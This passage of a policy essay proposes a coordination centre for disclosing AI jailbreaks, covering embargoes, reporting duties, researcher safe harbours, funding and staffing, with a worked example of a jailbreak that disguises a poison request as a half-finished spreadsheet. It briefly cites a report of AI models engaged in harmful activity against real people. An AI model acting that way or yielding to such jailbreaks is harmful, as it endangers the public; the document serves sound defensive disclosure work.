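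A coordination body would also have to reach deployers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. Tags could let a pharmacy, for example, subscribe to alerts about the open-weight model behind its chatbot and hear about a flaw that the model's developer might never have passed on. But criminals could subscribe too, so staff would have to check each applicant. Some businesses also don't know which model is inside the software they bought.

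Analysts can't rely on an ordinary account to reproduce a flaw, because the company may suspend an account that keeps asking for dangerous material, or update the model before they finish. The centre would need accounts exempt from suspension and access to the old version for a few weeks. It would also need permission to run many tests. By the same calculation as for the pharmacy chatbot, 300 attempts without a dangerous answer would give 95% confidence that the true rate of such answers is below 1%.

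Companies have good reason to hesitate, because anyone who stole one of these accounts could misuse the model without interruption. They could reduce the risk by limiting each account to the models in an open case and logging every request.

### When companies must tell the centre

Companies find many flaws themselves, and a centre can't warn anyone about a flaw that a company keeps to itself, as Meltdown showed. Several arrangements for sharing information about AI incidents already exist.

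| Arrangement | What it covers | Who receives the information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signs of serious harm | Governments and other AI companies | Political commitment without a deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Regulators | Law |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreak data and defences | Member companies | Agreement between members |
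| SAFE | AI security incidents and near misses | Participants and affected organisations | Draft |

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Its text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them in general terms to information sharing and early warning. On incidents, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. A coordination centre could be such a mechanism, but nobody has promised to create one.

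The Dutch government's copy of the declaration lists nine countries and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies, and reported a French safety group's complaint that the declaration was too weak. The text remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, which may explain the extra countries in the Dutch copy. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list, so even a much stronger declaration with the same signatories would leave out several major developers.

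The EU AI Act has legal force, but *FLARE-AI* describes the Act's reporting duty as covering incidents in high-risk systems. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw before anyone gets hurt may therefore have no duty to report it under Article 73, although that is when a coordinator could help most.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share jailbreak data. Outsiders currently can't tell how much the members use it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish this. The SAFE draft would go further if companies adopted it. Participants would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft includes time limits, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

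None of the arrangements now in force appears to require a company to tell an independent centre about a flaw that hasn't yet caused harm. A centre could ask its members to report a serious flaw within 72 hours of confirming it, unless the flaw clearly depends on something unique to their own product. Companies wouldn't have to test their rivals' models before reporting. Such testing could take weeks and might break the rivals' terms of use.

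Persuading developers to sign up would be hard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence. Developers may also fear the government's reaction. An alleged jailbreak reportedly led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Developers may therefore not want a centre to notify them and government officials of a flaw on the same day.

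### Embargoes without a complete fix

Since an AI flaw may never have a complete fix, the centre would have to decide how much improvement is enough. It could set a publication date at the start, along with a target such as no dangerous answers in 300 new attempts. The attempts should include reworded requests, or a company could meet the target by blocking only the exact sentence in the flaw report.

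Missing the target matters even when the remaining failure rate looks small. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends accounts after five attempts, the chance per account falls to about 10%, though a determined attacker can open more accounts.

Google argues that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, an embargo of several weeks should usually be enough for a model the company runs itself. But a hastily built filter may also block harmless questions. If a model receives two million ordinary chemistry questions a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them would refuse 10,000, so a company may have a good case for asking for another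 two weeks to improve its filter.

For an open-weight model, the centre can't delay disclosure until everyone has replaced their copy. The embargo can at least give the developer time to release a better version and large hosting services time to put a filter in front of the old one.

### Warnings that don't teach the attack

Once a company has updated a hosted model, most users don't have to install anything. The warning is mainly for businesses that run their own copies, and for people who may have acted on a bad answer. The pharmacy, for instance, would need to know when the flaw began so it could contact customers who had asked about doses.

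Explaining how a jailbreak works may give away the attack, since using one can require only typing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after the embargo but keep harmful answers and full prompts private. Even a general description might be enough for a skilled reader to rebuild the attack. Before publication, the centre could test for this by giving the draft to an analyst who hasn't seen the case and to a capable AI model, and asking each to reconstruct the attack.

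### Legal protection for reporters

Researchers often have to break a company's rules to find a jailbreak, because usage policies forbid requests for harmful material. Terms of service may also prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, according to Bugcrowd, which sells bounty services and so gains from more reporting. Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours, a legal one against lawsuits and a technical one against account bans. Without the second, a researcher could lose their account halfway through testing and be unable to finish the report.

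Non-disclosure agreements are another obstacle. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, even after they are resolved, and OpenAI's similar bounty keeps all findings confidential. Participants in either programme can't safely assume they may report the same flaw to another developer. But Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and explicitly allows reports to other vendors, so the restriction is avoidable.

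A centre could require its members not to sue or ban good-faith researchers, and to let anyone report a flaw to the centre regardless of other agreements they have signed. These rules wouldn't bind non-members, and only a change in the law could rule out criminal prosecution.

Companies would also want a way to tell researchers from attackers, since both send the same requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose checking the identity of everyone who submits a report, but that would exclude people who need anonymity. The centre could instead accept anonymous reports, but require people to identify themselves before they receive advance permission to test or see details of other companies' flaws.

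### Money that one sponsor can't withdraw

No company or agency should provide so much of the budget that the centre would have to close without it, or would soften a warning to keep its funding. Suppose five sponsors each pay a fifth of the budget and, as in the earlier illustration, each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that at least one leaves is 41%, but the chance that two or more leave is only about 8%. A reserve worth a fifth of the budget would cover the loss in most years, although a recession or a political dispute could make several leave at once.

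A coordination body need not close if it loses a major sponsor. A cybersecurity information-sharing centre at the nonprofit CIS lost its federal funding but intended to keep operating, according to CIS's *‘It’s not over’* (2026).

### One flaw in five models

Suppose a researcher finds that chatbots will explain how to make a poison if the request looks like a half-finished spreadsheet. The trick works on the models that four companies, A to D, run on their own servers, and on an open-weight model from a fifth company. The researcher reports it to the centre.

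The next day, a coordinator finds no earlier report of the trick, and analysts try it 300 times on each model. Software sets aside the refusals and a chemist reads the other answers, because a recipe that sounds confident but is useless is much less dangerous than a correct one. On day 3, the coordinator sends each of the five companies the method and its own results, and proposes to publish 45 days later. Company D sends only an automated reply.

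By day 14, three companies have added filters. The coordinator now tells the largest services hosting the open-weight model, so they can do the same. The model's developer releases a new version on day 30. On day 40, the analysts test everything again with reworded requests.

| Model | Dangerous answers in 300 attempts, day 1 | Dangerous answers in 300 attempts, day 40 | Entry in the public warning |
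|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 186 | 0 | Repaired as far as tests show |
| Company B | 123 | 6 | Partly repaired |
| Company C | 54 | 0 | Repaired as far as tests show |
| Company D | 15 | 15 | No response |
| Open-weight model | 210 | 3, in the new version | Upgrade; older copies still affected |

Company D's model was the safest of the five at first and is now the least safe, apart from old copies of the open-weight model. Its 5% failure rate gives an attacker who tries 50 times a 92% chance of success. If the centre lists D as "no response", attackers who already know the trick will learn that it still works on D's model. If the centre leaves D out, D's customers get no warning and D has little reason to act. Naming D is probably right, as long as the coordinator has first tried to reach D's executives and the warning doesn't mention spreadsheets.

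The centre publishes its warning on day 48. It credits the researcher and tells businesses with their own copies of the open-weight model to install the new version or add a filter. It keeps the figures private because they would show attackers which model to try first. A month later, the analysts repeat the test in case an update has brought the flaw back.

### How many people it would take

Nobody appears to have published a yearly number of AI-flaw cases or the hours each one takes, so any staffing estimate has to rest on assumptions. The spreadsheet case might take about 150 hours:

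- 5 for checking the report and looking for duplicates
- 40 for testing the models
- 20 for the chemist, who has to read about 600 answers at two minutes each
- 35 for finding and briefing the companies and hosting services
- 30 for negotiation
- 20 for the warning.

The table assumes that sorting takes two hours per report. One report in ten becomes a 20-hour case involving a single company, and one in fifty becomes a case like the spreadsheet flaw. Each year, an employee works 1,500 hours on cases and costs $250,000, the figure used earlier for CERT/CC.

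| | Quiet year | Middle estimate | Busy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours spent sorting | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours on single-company cases | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours on multi-company cases | 1,500 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Staff needed | 2.3 | 9.3 | 47 |
| Cost | $0.6 million | $2.3 million | $11.7 million |

If 5% of reports, rather than 2%, involved several companies, the middle estimate would rise from about nine people to 15. AI tools could do much of the sorting and testing, but probably less of the negotiation. The figures leave out managers, lawyers and the engineers who maintain the platform. Adding five such staff would bring the middle estimate to about $3.6 million a year.

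The quiet-year figure is too low for a centre that promises to respond at any hour. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or about six employees, even if hardly any reports come in.

### Who could run it

The case for using CERT/CC and CISA is that they already do most of this work. CERT/CC has a platform, vendor contacts, an AI response team and a link to FLARE-AI. CISA (2025) published a voluntary process for companies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to share AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A new body would need years to earn the same trust, and in the meantime it would add another option for people who are already unsure where to report a flaw.

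This argument is strong for flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs, such as hidden instructions that make an agent leak someone's email. It is weaker for the pharmacy chatbot, because neither organisation specialises in medicine and the response team prioritises defence and critical infrastructure. Both also depend on federal money. Companies may also worry about legal exposure. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, a new government council for discussing threats with industry lacks the liability protection its predecessor gave participants.

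Government AI institutes have more relevant testing skills. According to Muncaster, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations. Such an institute could reproduce the spreadsheet flaw faster than CERT/CC. But a company may be reluctant to confide in part of a government that could restrict its product, particularly after what happened to Fable 5, and developers in other countries may be even more reluctant.

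An industry body could probably get the fastest cooperation, because its members control the models. The Frontier Model Forum already has a sharing agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The White House ordered a separate information-sharing centre for AI security in 2025. In February 2026, a CISA official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the centre and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

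The main objection to an industry body is that companies would judge flaws in their own products. They could agree to call a jailbreak minor, or delay a warning that embarrassed all of them, and the pharmacy would have no say. SAFE's organisers seem aware of the problem. Their draft says that no single vendor should control the findings, and the alliance behind it moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*). These measures address control by one company, but not the companies' shared interest in keeping flaws quiet.

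A new nonprofit could put researchers, deployers and outside experts on its board and take money from several countries. Akrites, which coordinates fixes for open-source software, is a partial precedent. The Linux Foundation says Akrites has a shared response team and seed funding from Alpha-Omega, another of its projects. But a new nonprofit would start without contacts, model access or any power to make companies respond, and it would need other funding once its seed money ran out.

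The most practical first step may be a separately funded AI team at CERT/CC, with outside specialists to judge AI models' answers on medicine, chemistry and other subjects. The team could begin with serious flaws that affect several companies' models and publish its caseload, which would replace the guesses in the staffing table. The sponsors' contract should let the team take its contacts and case records to a nonprofit if federal support ends or companies stop trusting a government-funded host.
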